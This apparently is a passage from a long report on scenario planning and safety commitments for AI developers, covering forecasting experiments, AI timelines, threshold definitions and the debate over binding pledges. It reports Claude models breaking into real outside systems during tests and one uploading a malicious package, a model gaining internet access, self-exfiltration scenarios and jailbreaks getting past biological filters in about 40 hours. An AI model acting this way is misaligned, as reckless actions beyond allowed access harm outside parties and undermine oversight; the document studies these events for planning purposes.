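| **Specific projects (least flexible)** | 65% | 50% |
| **Second least flexible** | 15% | 15% |
| **Second most flexible** | 12% | 23% |
| **Money set aside (most flexible)** | 7% | 11% |

This is a sizeable shift for one day's work. But the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so the experts may have guessed which answer a scenario workshop was supposed to produce. The significance test also treated the before and after answers as independent, although they came from the same 27 people, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

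Flexibility isn't always an advantage either. A transport agency that waits can learn more before it builds, but flexibility in a safety commitment can simply leave the company free to carry on. Public goals are the most flexible of the invented developer's three promises, and they have the highest worst-case regret in the original table.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran the most relevant comparison in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, because they tested scenarios against forecasts instead of against nothing. Participants recommended how to manage a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future, using software that encouraged them to explore many strategies. One version of the software gave best-estimate probabilities and the other gave alternative scenarios, according to Columbia University's description of the project.

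The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy, one that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the greater attention these people paid to the worst futures. Such attention can also mislead, as it would have misled the invented developer if the developer had compared its promises only by their worst losses.

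Because the fishery was hypothetical, the researchers could decide in advance what counted as a successful choice, which is impossible with most real strategic decisions. They favored strategies that do well across all the futures, a good standard under deep uncertainty. If the forecasts had been reliable, a strategy that did best in the most likely futures might have been better. The experiment therefore supports using scenarios when forecasts are poor, but it can't show that forecasts of AI are poor enough to justify using them.

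The third student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An executive with this bias might accept a pause that "keeps 80% of customers" and reject one that "loses 20%". The students also rated their decisions as better, but this may be because they had just put a lot of work into them.

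### Computer-found scenarios

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied scenario discovery, in which a computer searches for the conditions that make a plan fail. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on how the computer should describe these conditions. It usually sets a separate limit for each factor. Alternatively, it can combine several factors into a new one, which can make the description simpler and more accurate.

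In the invented developer's small simulation, the earlier description of when the pause failed set separate limits for the rival's pace and the developer's building time, and 62.5% of the futures it included were failures. The developer could instead say that the pause is in danger when a careless rival builds a new model at least a month faster than the developer builds its safeguards. This description includes seven futures, five of which are all the failures, so its density rises to 71%. It is also easier to remember.

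Users preferred combined factors of this kind mainly when the original factors were conceptually similar, as in the example, where both numbers are lengths of time. A factor that combined months with the number of auditors might fit the data better, but few executives would understand it.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who saw a use for both kinds of scenario. The experts found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-generated scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. This is consistent with a developer starting with a workshop and then modeling the promises it is seriously considering. But the study measured what people preferred and thought useful, and didn't test whether either kind of scenario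 led them to better choices.

### When every story seems likely

The best-known evidence against scenario exercises comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* draws on almost 20 years of experts' political and economic forecasts. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes usually made better forecasts.

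In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was voting on separation. They first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results, economic downturns and how bitter the dispute became. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes.

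Tetlock, whom the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a post for Econlib (2006), explains that in such stories "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and people struggle to keep all the other possibilities in mind. They give each story a probability that might be reasonable if it were the only one.

Suppose a manager at the invented developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will steal its model weights in the next 18 months, and an 80% chance that nobody will. A facilitator then asks her about four kinds of theft that don't overlap. She can imagine each in detail, and gives 15% to a foreign government's hackers, 12% to a bribed employee, 10% to criminals and 8% to a dishonest supplier. These add up to 45%, more than double her original figure. She still gives 80% to no theft, so her total is 125%.

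People often fix this by scaling the numbers down until they add up to 100%, which makes the chance of theft 45 ÷ 125 = 36%. Her probabilities are now consistent, but her estimate of the chance of theft has risen from 20% to 36% although she has learned nothing new about thieves. The exercise didn't raise her estimate for "nobody steals anything" because that outcome offers little to tell a story about.

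Something similar happened to Tetlock's foxes. After adjusting their probabilities to add up to 1, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to Econlib, the exercise raised experts' probabilities for events that never happened, especially among foxes who specialized in the topic. This is worrying for AI developers because their planning teams are likely to be full of open-minded specialists.

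The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the faulty totals because it depends on what happened to Canada. If the country had broken up, the experts who raised their probability of a breakup would have looked more accurate. A total of 2.09 is wrong whatever happens, because the probabilities should add up to 1.

Planners who follow Wack can reply that they never ask for probabilities, but people may still make the error without stating one. For example, an executive who has just heard four convincing stories about theft may spend too much on security and too little on testing.

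Vivid stories can also help people who have been ignoring an extreme future. Schoemaker suggested in 1993 that scenario planning reduced confidence in this way, through the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. On this account, the same error causes both the benefit and the harm, and a team benefits only if it had been paying too little attention to extremes.

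Researchers still disagree about that explanation. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argued for more experiments on scenario planning and noted that Phadnis and colleagues had not replicated Schoemaker's result. Schoemaker objected to the comparison. Replying to him and other critics, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) agreed that the two studies had used different procedures, but argued that if the conjunction fallacy caused the effect, similar results should have appeared in the transport workshops. They had also tested the explanation in their own experiment, though they didn't think it could settle the matter alone.

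### Training people to avoid the error

A later experiment suggests that the damage Tetlock found is avoidable. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and average several estimates.

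The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone in the first year. Scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), twice the scale used earlier for AI forecasts, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
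|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| **Scenario** | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| **Probability** | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. Both differences were statistically significant, but the benefit of scenario training was small and did not appear at every stage. In the last week, team forecasters with scenario training did slightly worse than those with none (0.24 against 0.22). The researchers kept only probability training for the second year.

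This study has the strongest design in this section, with random assignment, a control group and answers checked against real events. But it tested a short course rather than a planning workshop, and the questions stayed open for only about three months on average. It also cannot show which part of the course helped. The warnings about bad totals may have mattered more than the advice to imagine new futures.

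An AI developer can copy the warnings with little effort by asking people for probabilities before they read the scenarios, asking again afterwards, and requiring them to explain any increase. If the manager in the theft example can't point to a new fact that justifies the rise from 20% to 36%, she should probably go back to 20%.

### How far do people stretch?

Scenario workshops ask for plausible extremes, partly because planners believe that the word "plausible" leads people to consider more extreme outcomes than "probable" does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 people recruited online. Participants saw diagrams of the forces behind UK house prices and COVID-19 deaths, then each gave a high and a low value for a date in the near future. Depending on the group, the instructions asked for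 "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

For house prices, where the starting value was £264,244, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For COVID-19 deaths, "surprising" also gave the widest range, and the difference between the other two words was too small to rule out chance. More complicated diagrams made no significant difference in either case.

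As one might expect, people gave more extreme numbers when asked for surprising ones. The more useful finding is that asking for "plausible" numbers moved people so little beyond what they already expected. The invented developer's fast pole, a new generation every three months, may reflect what its staff already thought was likely. If asked for a surprising pace, they might have said one month.

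But a wider range isn't necessarily better. The researchers didn't score the ranges against what later happened, and anyone can include the truth by making a range wide enough. The participants weren't experts in either topic, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, so a group of specialists might respond differently to the wording.

Real scenario projects often miss surprises too. The European Environment Agency's review describes a US commission that warned of major terrorist attacks before 11 September 2001. The commission's staff examined 20 scenario studies of national security and found that all tended to extend current concerns into the future. Half of the 22 scenario studies in another comparison included a sudden break with the past. All but one of those came from an intuitive rather than a formal process, and none came from a computer model. Scenario discovery may therefore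 be good at finding dangerous combinations of familiar factors but still miss events that nobody modeled.

### Evidence from companies

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people before and after scenario projects. The subtitle mentions four companies, but the paper describes ten organizations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well statements about decision-making described them. A comparison group of 44 people who took no part in the projects answered the same questions.

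| Decision-making style | Participants, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** (logical and systematic) | 3.78 → 2.71 | 2.97 → 2.96 |
| **Intuitive** (relies on hunches) | 2.91 → 4.02 | 2.68 → 2.66 |
| **Dependent** (seeks advice) | 2.85 → 3.57 | 2.89 → 2.96 |
| **Avoidant** (puts decisions off) | 2.36 → 1.67 | 2.31 → 2.77 |
| **Spontaneous** (decides on impulse) | 2.54 → 1.85 | 3.01 → 2.94 |

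These changes are very large for a survey of this kind. Bodin and colleagues welcome the shift towards intuition as a sign of more creative thinking, and putting off fewer decisions also seems like an improvement. But the rational scale includes a statement about double-checking sources before deciding, and it would be alarming if a safety team left a workshop less inclined to do that.

The participants may not have changed as much as they reported. They had just spent several workshops being encouraged to think differently, and would have known what the organizers hoped to hear. The comparison group consisted of volunteers who started with a much lower rational score. Chermack also designed the version of scenario planning that the study tested.

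A 2001 study by Phelps and colleagues looked at financial results, which are harder to fake than survey answers. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital than those that didn't. The European Environment Agency said it had found no other study that measured the effect of scenario planning on organizations' performance. Phadnis and colleagues point out that causation could run the other way, because stronger companies may be more likely to do scenario planning.

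An invented example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose 100 strong companies earn a 10% return, 100 weak ones earn 2%, and scenario planning has no effect on returns. Sixty of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones use scenario planning because they can spare the staff. A study would then find an average return of 8% for the companies that use it and about 4.7% for those that don't.

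The European Environment Agency's review covered 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make for scenarios. It was more positive about smaller benefits, such as learning and questioning old assumptions. It also cited research suggesting that managers may reject a scenario that contains a threat they cannot deal with. That could be a problem for a developer whose scenarios include one in which no safety method works. Robert Lempert was a co-author of the review's underlying study, the fisheries experiment, and the work on computer-found scenarios, so these sources are less independent than they seem.

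### Nobody has tested a safety commitment

None of these studies involved an AI developer or a safety commitment, and none tested whether organizations that used scenarios kept their promises more often, or caused less harm, than those that didn't.

Some researchers doubt that experiments can answer such questions. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that laboratory experiments remove the complexity that shapes how organizations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that organizations are complex but think parts of the method are still worth testing separately, as they did with the word "plausible". They add that researchers have tested the effectiveness of only a few of the method's 23 variations.

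The transport workshops probably come closest to testing the invented developer's method, since experts in the field used a two-axis grid to judge real options. But those experts used the scenarios only once and weren't accountable for their recommendations. Shell's managers worked with scenarios year after year, which Phadnis and colleagues say might affect people differently. Unlike the transport experts, who gave up nothing by changing their minds, the developer's executives would also have to live with the result. If they promised to pause, their company could lose customers and some of them could lose their bonuses.

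## Can scenarios keep up with fast AI progress?

The invented developer needs its grid to stay useful for 18 months. In that time, events could settle one of the axes, for example if fast progress becomes so obvious that nobody plans for slow progress any more. An axis could also lose its meaning. Whether AI could pass professional exams was once uncertain, but it would be a useless axis today. If either happens before the developer has carried out its plan, part of the grid will describe futures that can no longer occur.

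### How long does an axis last?

Suppose events have a 4% chance each month of settling an axis or making it meaningless, and the two axes are independent. The chance that one axis is still open after 18 months is 0.96¹⁸, or about 48%, and the chance that both are still open is about 23%. If the developer could carry out its plan in six months, these chances would be 78% and 61%. The 4% is invented, but the risk grows with the length of the plan.

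The Centre for Future Generations finished its scenarios in April 2025. They differed partly on whether automated research would take off or progress would level off. Nineteen months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research. This makes levelling off harder to believe, but it doesn't settle the question, because the think tank set a different test for automated research.

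The usual reply is that scenarios aren't forecasts and only have to be useful. If progress turns out to be fast, the developer can ignore the scenarios that assumed slow progress and use the plans it made for fast progress. That is a good reply, but it could excuse almost any set of scenarios unless the developer says in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable test is that scenarios have failed if something happens within their time horizon that changes what the developer should promise, and either no scenario included anything like it or the signposts gave too little warning to respond. By this test, a wrong date matters only if it leaves the developer with too little time to respond.

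### How far the forecasts have moved

In a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe how expectations about advanced AI have changed. They had language models do most of the drafting, then checked and revised the text themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute reported newer forecasts from its panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The two publications use different definitions, so their dates aren't directly comparable:

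| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers, surveyed in 2022 and 2023** | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060, then 2047 |
| **The same surveys** | Full automation of labor, which also depends on businesses using the machines | 2164, then 2116 |
| **Metaculus, in 2020 and early 2026** | AGI by the site's own criteria, which are easier to meet than many definitions | About 2070, then about 2033 |
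| **Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026** | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

In the 2023 survey, the researchers' answers to the first two questions were 69 years apart. The table also lists 2047 for two different milestones. Definitions also vary within each publication. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's first milestone once as beating people at every task and elsewhere as doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The institute's panel question refers to 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote refers to top human performance.

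The panel's dates are also conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The median year under that condition is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same method gives 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime between those years.

Near-term forecasts can go out of date much sooner. The panel also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had appeared within 18 days, before the survey closed.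 The jump looks sudden partly because METR measures models only occasionally.

Forecasts can reverse direction. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and public forecasters who revised their dates that year mostly moved them later. In the first months of 2026, they moved them earlier again. Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 to be "of limited operational consequence". That may be true for a government building up expertise over many years, but the difference matters to a developer whose promise runs until mid-2028. Such reversals are a good reason to keep both ends of an axis in the plan instead of redrawing the grid after every new forecast.

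### One threshold, three definitions

A developer can tell which end of an axis it is near only if it has defined both ends clearly. Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows how hard this is. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

Readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in April that it had meant the first. It would now compare the actual pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It also added a separate test of whether models could replace all its researchers and engineers.

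Under the new comparison, a constant or slowing pace of progress could still have met the threshold. Anthropic ruled this out in July because AI might only be offsetting a slowdown with other causes, and the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The pace must now also be double the fastest Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help.

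These changes can reverse the answer. Suppose the average pace of progress in 2018–2024 was 1, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 1.2. By 2027, the pace would have slowed to 0.6 without AI's help, but AI raises it to 1.3.

| Wording | Pace needed to cross the threshold | Does a pace of 1.3 cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | 2 × 1 = 2 | No |
| **April** | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | Yes |
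| **July** | The larger of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | No |

The July wording fits Anthropic's stated purpose best. But in this example AI is responsible for more than half of all progress, and a company that depends so heavily on AI systems to do its research needs to watch them closely even if the overall pace is ordinary.

Even a clear definition doesn't guarantee an early warning. According to Zinner, an earlier version of Anthropic's November filing said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. If its models had already crossed it by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the announcement on 10 November came nearly four months late. That is longer than a model generation lasts in the invented fast scenarios.

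The invented developer's own definition of fast progress, a new model generation every three months, has a similar weakness because companies decide for themselves what to call a new generation.

### Two surprises in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

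OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Published scenarios had come close to such events without preparing developers for them:

- **Anthropic's scenarios:** Appendix A is about competitors, and the three scenarios from 2023 are about how hard safety is. Neither set includes an accident during a test.
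- **The Centre for Future Generations:** One ending has a wave of automated hacking, but it begins when outsiders remove a public model's protections.
- **AI 2027:** The fictional safety team worries that a model could hack its way onto other computers if it escaped. The real models were carrying out the task they had been given, on the wrong targets.
- **The crisis library for governments:** Its classification has a place for an unintended cyberattack by an AI that acts alone and that few people have. But a place in a classification is not a plan for the company running the test.

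Mengesha had identified the gap before the incidents, arguing that developers' policies had no explicit triggers or responses for ambiguous failures. One of his examples was a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous the situation is.

The invented developer's grid also fails the test. All three of its candidate promises are about what to do when a new model is ready before its safeguards, and none covers an accident during testing. The developer also assumed a pause would last months, whereas OpenAI's lasted 11 days, about an eighth of a three-month model generation. A promise to stop for a few days after any such accident would probably have been a robust commitment, because it would do the developer little harm in all four scenarios, but nothing in the grid prompted anyone to suggest it.

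The developer's signposts wouldn't have helped either, since they track release dates, rivals' filters and stolen weights. A much simpler signpost might have helped. Before every test, a program could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and raise an alarm if it succeeded. A team could have thought of this check without hindsight by listing the assumptions in its plans, such as that models under test can't reach the outside world, and finding a way to check each one.

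Accidents at other companies are useful signposts too. Anthropic disclosed its first case on 30 July, 52 days before OpenAI's pause began. That was enough time for any developer to check its own test environments.

### How accurate are dated storylines?

Storylines are easier to grade than grids because they include predictions of what will happen and when. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It anticipated the rise of chatbots, models that write out their reasoning step by step, and better results from giving models more computing power when they answer. That is impressive for a story covering five years, but these successes don't show how many of its other predictions were wrong.

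Kokotajlo and his co-authors have graded *AI 2027* more systematically. In mid-2026, they estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the story, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At that pace, an event that the story places 18 months after publication would happen after 20 to 26 months. A developer that used the story to schedule its safeguards would have had two to eight months more than it expected.

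The grade is less independent than one from outsiders would be. The authors also left out some older predictions, such as those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, and had too little data to assess the leading Chinese company's computing power.

The authors' comments on individual predictions are more informative than the overall pace. They thought the story's section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, was very accurate. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which didn't seem to have happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. The story's leading company has security that can keep out organized criminals, but the authors doubted that the real leading companies had security that good.

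So the story was more accurate about the technology than about how governments, companies and the public would respond. The invented developer could reasonably use it to think about the pace of progress, but should be more careful about borrowing its assumptions about rivals, which the developer's contingent pause depends on.

An inexact storyline can still help with a decision. The authors calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, a leading company would have AI that it valued more than all its human programmers by mid-2027, or by early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fall within the developer's 18 months, so it should prepare for that milestone in either case.

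### Signposts that someone can measure

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan and suggest two: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are much clearer than "progress speeds up", but neither is easy to measure.

METR's tests may not be able to show when AI reaches the first. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The same model scored 3 hours and 6 minutes in the panel's question, which required 80% success, whereas METR's main measure requires only 50%. A signpost that gives a task length without a success rate could therefore be five times too high or too low.

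The second trigger depends on what companies can learn about their own work. Favaro and Clark, who both work at Anthropic, report that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made coding four times faster on average. METR measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among outside developers, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

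Benchmarks can also stop being useful. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and newer models are now hard to tell apart by their scores. One signpost in the RAND review is itself outdated. A table puts the best models well below expert level on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, but another chapter gives a score of about 85% from February 2026.

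Sarma and colleagues therefore advise combining several imperfect measures. The developer could review its commitment whenever two of three measures cross levels it set in advance, and name a replacement for any test that models are close to mastering. This system needs upkeep, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Mengesha also warns that false alarms create pressure to relax the standards.

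### Reviews that speed up with progress

A yearly review is too slow if new models arrive every three months. A review triggered by events can adjust to the pace of progress automatically. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 policy required it to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it.

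The current policy's example of a normal year has a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. At double the pace, or an 81-fold increase in a year, a fourfold increase takes only 3.8 months and would come before the fixed six-month limit.

More frequent reviews can be less thorough. Anthropic found that its previous three-month limit made teams favor frequent testing over thorough testing. A developer could address this by doing a full review every six months and a short one after any major event to decide whether the next full review should come early.

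Sarma and colleagues are wary of tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them. But a company can commit to reviewing its plan after a certain event without committing to a particular result. In its April 2026 policy, for example, Anthropic promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use posed significant new risks. That deadline is reasonable now, but in the fast scenarios 30 days would be a third of a model generation.

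### Shorter plans

The pace of progress matters less when the plan is shorter. According to Favaro and Clark, the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

| Length of plan | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| **18 months** | 6 times | 23 times |
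| **5 years** | About 380 times | About 33,000 times |

Two colleagues who disagree about the trend could easily use the same six-month plan, but over five years, the shortest period GO-Science recommends for scenarios, they would be planning for very different futures.

The method also has to be quick. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenarios, long enough for task lengths to double twice at the faster rate. A half-day workshop is much less thorough, but a company can hold one twice a year.

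Some work, such as strengthening security or passing new laws, takes longer than six months. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommendations would come too late if the shortest credible forecasts are right. The developer could plan on two horizons, reviewing its promises about particular models every six months and starting now on slow projects that would help in all four scenarios.

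### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can also affect the future they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving and became a target because chip companies expected to fall behind if they didn't meet it. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may likewise attract money and researchers, which would speed up progress.

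Anthropic's November announcement was partly a forecast, and it appeared in a document for investors. If it persuades investors to pay for more computing power, the forecast will be more likely to come true. Rivals who read it may also decide to move faster.

A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Suppose the invented developer publishes a scenario in which thieves steal a rival's model weights, and the rival improves its security in response. If no theft follows, a later reviewer might count the scenario as a false alarm even if it prevented the theft. The developer should therefore record what it hopes readers will do about each scenario it publishes, and check later whether they did it. This can't prove what would have happened otherwise, but it would help the reviewer distinguish a mistaken warning from one that worked.

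## Should a developer bind itself when it cannot foresee the future?

The invented developer can revise its scenarios every six months. If it can revise its promises just as easily, it may weaken or drop them when keeping them becomes expensive. If it can't, it may have to keep a promise based on a scenario that didn't happen.

Anthropic faced this choice in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. Its staff and critics have since argued in public about whether it should have dropped the promise, and whether it should have made it at all.

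### The case for staying flexible

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that a rigid promise helps prevent a company from doing the wrong thing later only if its author foresaw the future well. Otherwise, it makes it harder for the company to do the right thing. A burdensome promise that achieves little can also take safety staff away from more useful work, encourage people to follow its wording instead of its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety work.

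Karnofsky's best example of a promise that worked concerns jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had committed to making its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, and its researchers gave priority to better filters largely for that reason. But the filters also had to run cheaply inside Anthropic's products. Engineers had to keep updating them, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked. Partner companies that offered the models had to run the filters too. Much of this work fell to departments with other priorities, and a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved it without something like the policy.

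The record on security was mixed. Staff disagreed about whether they had promised to stop even their most skilled colleagues from stealing model weights. They worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave the company's network, and Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

The higher thresholds worked worst. People generally understood them to require protection against government-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to build such protection in that time without slowing down drastically, possibly pausing for years. The goal seemed too distant to create urgency. Anthropic also had a reason not to find that it had crossed a threshold, since the finding could force it to stop. Karnofsky felt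 "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

He concludes that safety goals should be ambitious but achievable. He compares them to running five kilometers, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record rather than the world record.

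When choosing each goal in Anthropic's Roadmap, the team asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was possible. It also asked in which worlds Anthropic might regret the commitment because using the same effort elsewhere would have reduced risk more. This is a scenario test that doesn't require a grid. The invented developer could ask the same question about its contingent pause. It might regret the promise if it spent a two-month pause finishing its weapons filters while the urgent danger was an accident during testing, as in the incidents of 2026.

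Anthropic reached its Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early. That fits Karnofsky's theory, but a company that chooses achievable goals will achieve many of them, so the early result can't show whether a harder goal would have led to more progress.

The rest of his evidence comes from one company, and he is defending a change that he led. One commenter also complained that the discussion had ignored the fortune he stands to gain, through his marriage, if Anthropic succeeds. People also disagree about how good the jailbreak safeguards are. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a reply that about ten hours of effort could jailbreak any model for a particular request. His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon that the safeguards didn't cover. The testers behind it then explained that they had later got past the biological filters too, in roughly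 40 hours, and had reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. The safeguards had clearly improved, but a working week was still enough to get past them.

### When nobody can show that the risk is low or high

The early proposals for if-then commitments assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, so that the developer could stop or at least raise the alarm. Karnofsky writes that in practice Anthropic has found itself in a "grey zone" where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

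In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models do well on most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong argument that they are safe. But a model that answers biology questions well won't necessarily enable a novice to make a weapon, and more realistic studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

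The effect of a promise to pause therefore depends heavily on who has to prove what. A developer that must pause until it can show that the risk is low may stop for years over a danger that doesn't exist. If it must pause only after someone shows that the risk is high, it may keep using a dangerous model for years.

One critic drew the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's account, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk, no company can know that it is acting safely, and that giving up fixed limits in response is reckless. Karnofsky replied that a flexible policy isn't necessarily more reckless than a strict one. He would find the objection stronger if pausing were the only way, or clearly the best way, to reduce risk, but he doesn't think it is.

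### The case for binding

A promise to pause matters most when pausing would mean losing customers or the company's lead, and the executives would rather carry on. It makes no difference if the company would have paused anyway. On this view, the pressure Karnofsky describes is a reason for a stronger promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the same critic argued that such pressure casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that the company had relieved it by removing the consequences. Karnofsky answered that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. But ordinary reluctance can bias a decision too, and it is harder for an outsider to detect.

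Other people may also have relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. He also says some people who wanted to beat China to advanced AI dismissed his warning that Chinese spies would steal the models, because they believed Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thought security that strong was out of reach and expected Anthropic to weaken the requirement before having to meet it. He and Karnofsky agree that the promise was unrealistic, but they disagree about what Anthropic owes the people who believed it.

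Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself, and takes much of the responsibility for the change himself. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. Habryka had cited comments by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who replied that he had only described the conditions for a pause in the policy as it then stood, and hadn't claimed they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

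The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with parts of both arguments in an essay published on 1 April 2026. He thought that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep its promise, it was right to admit this early instead of quietly changing the policy just before a risky release. But even when a company has a good reason to break a promise, people will trust its next one less, and a voluntary promise has force because people may be angry if it is broken. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do something unless it is truly committed to doing it. He also worries that the company could use its competitors' carelessness as an excuse to go ahead with almost anything.

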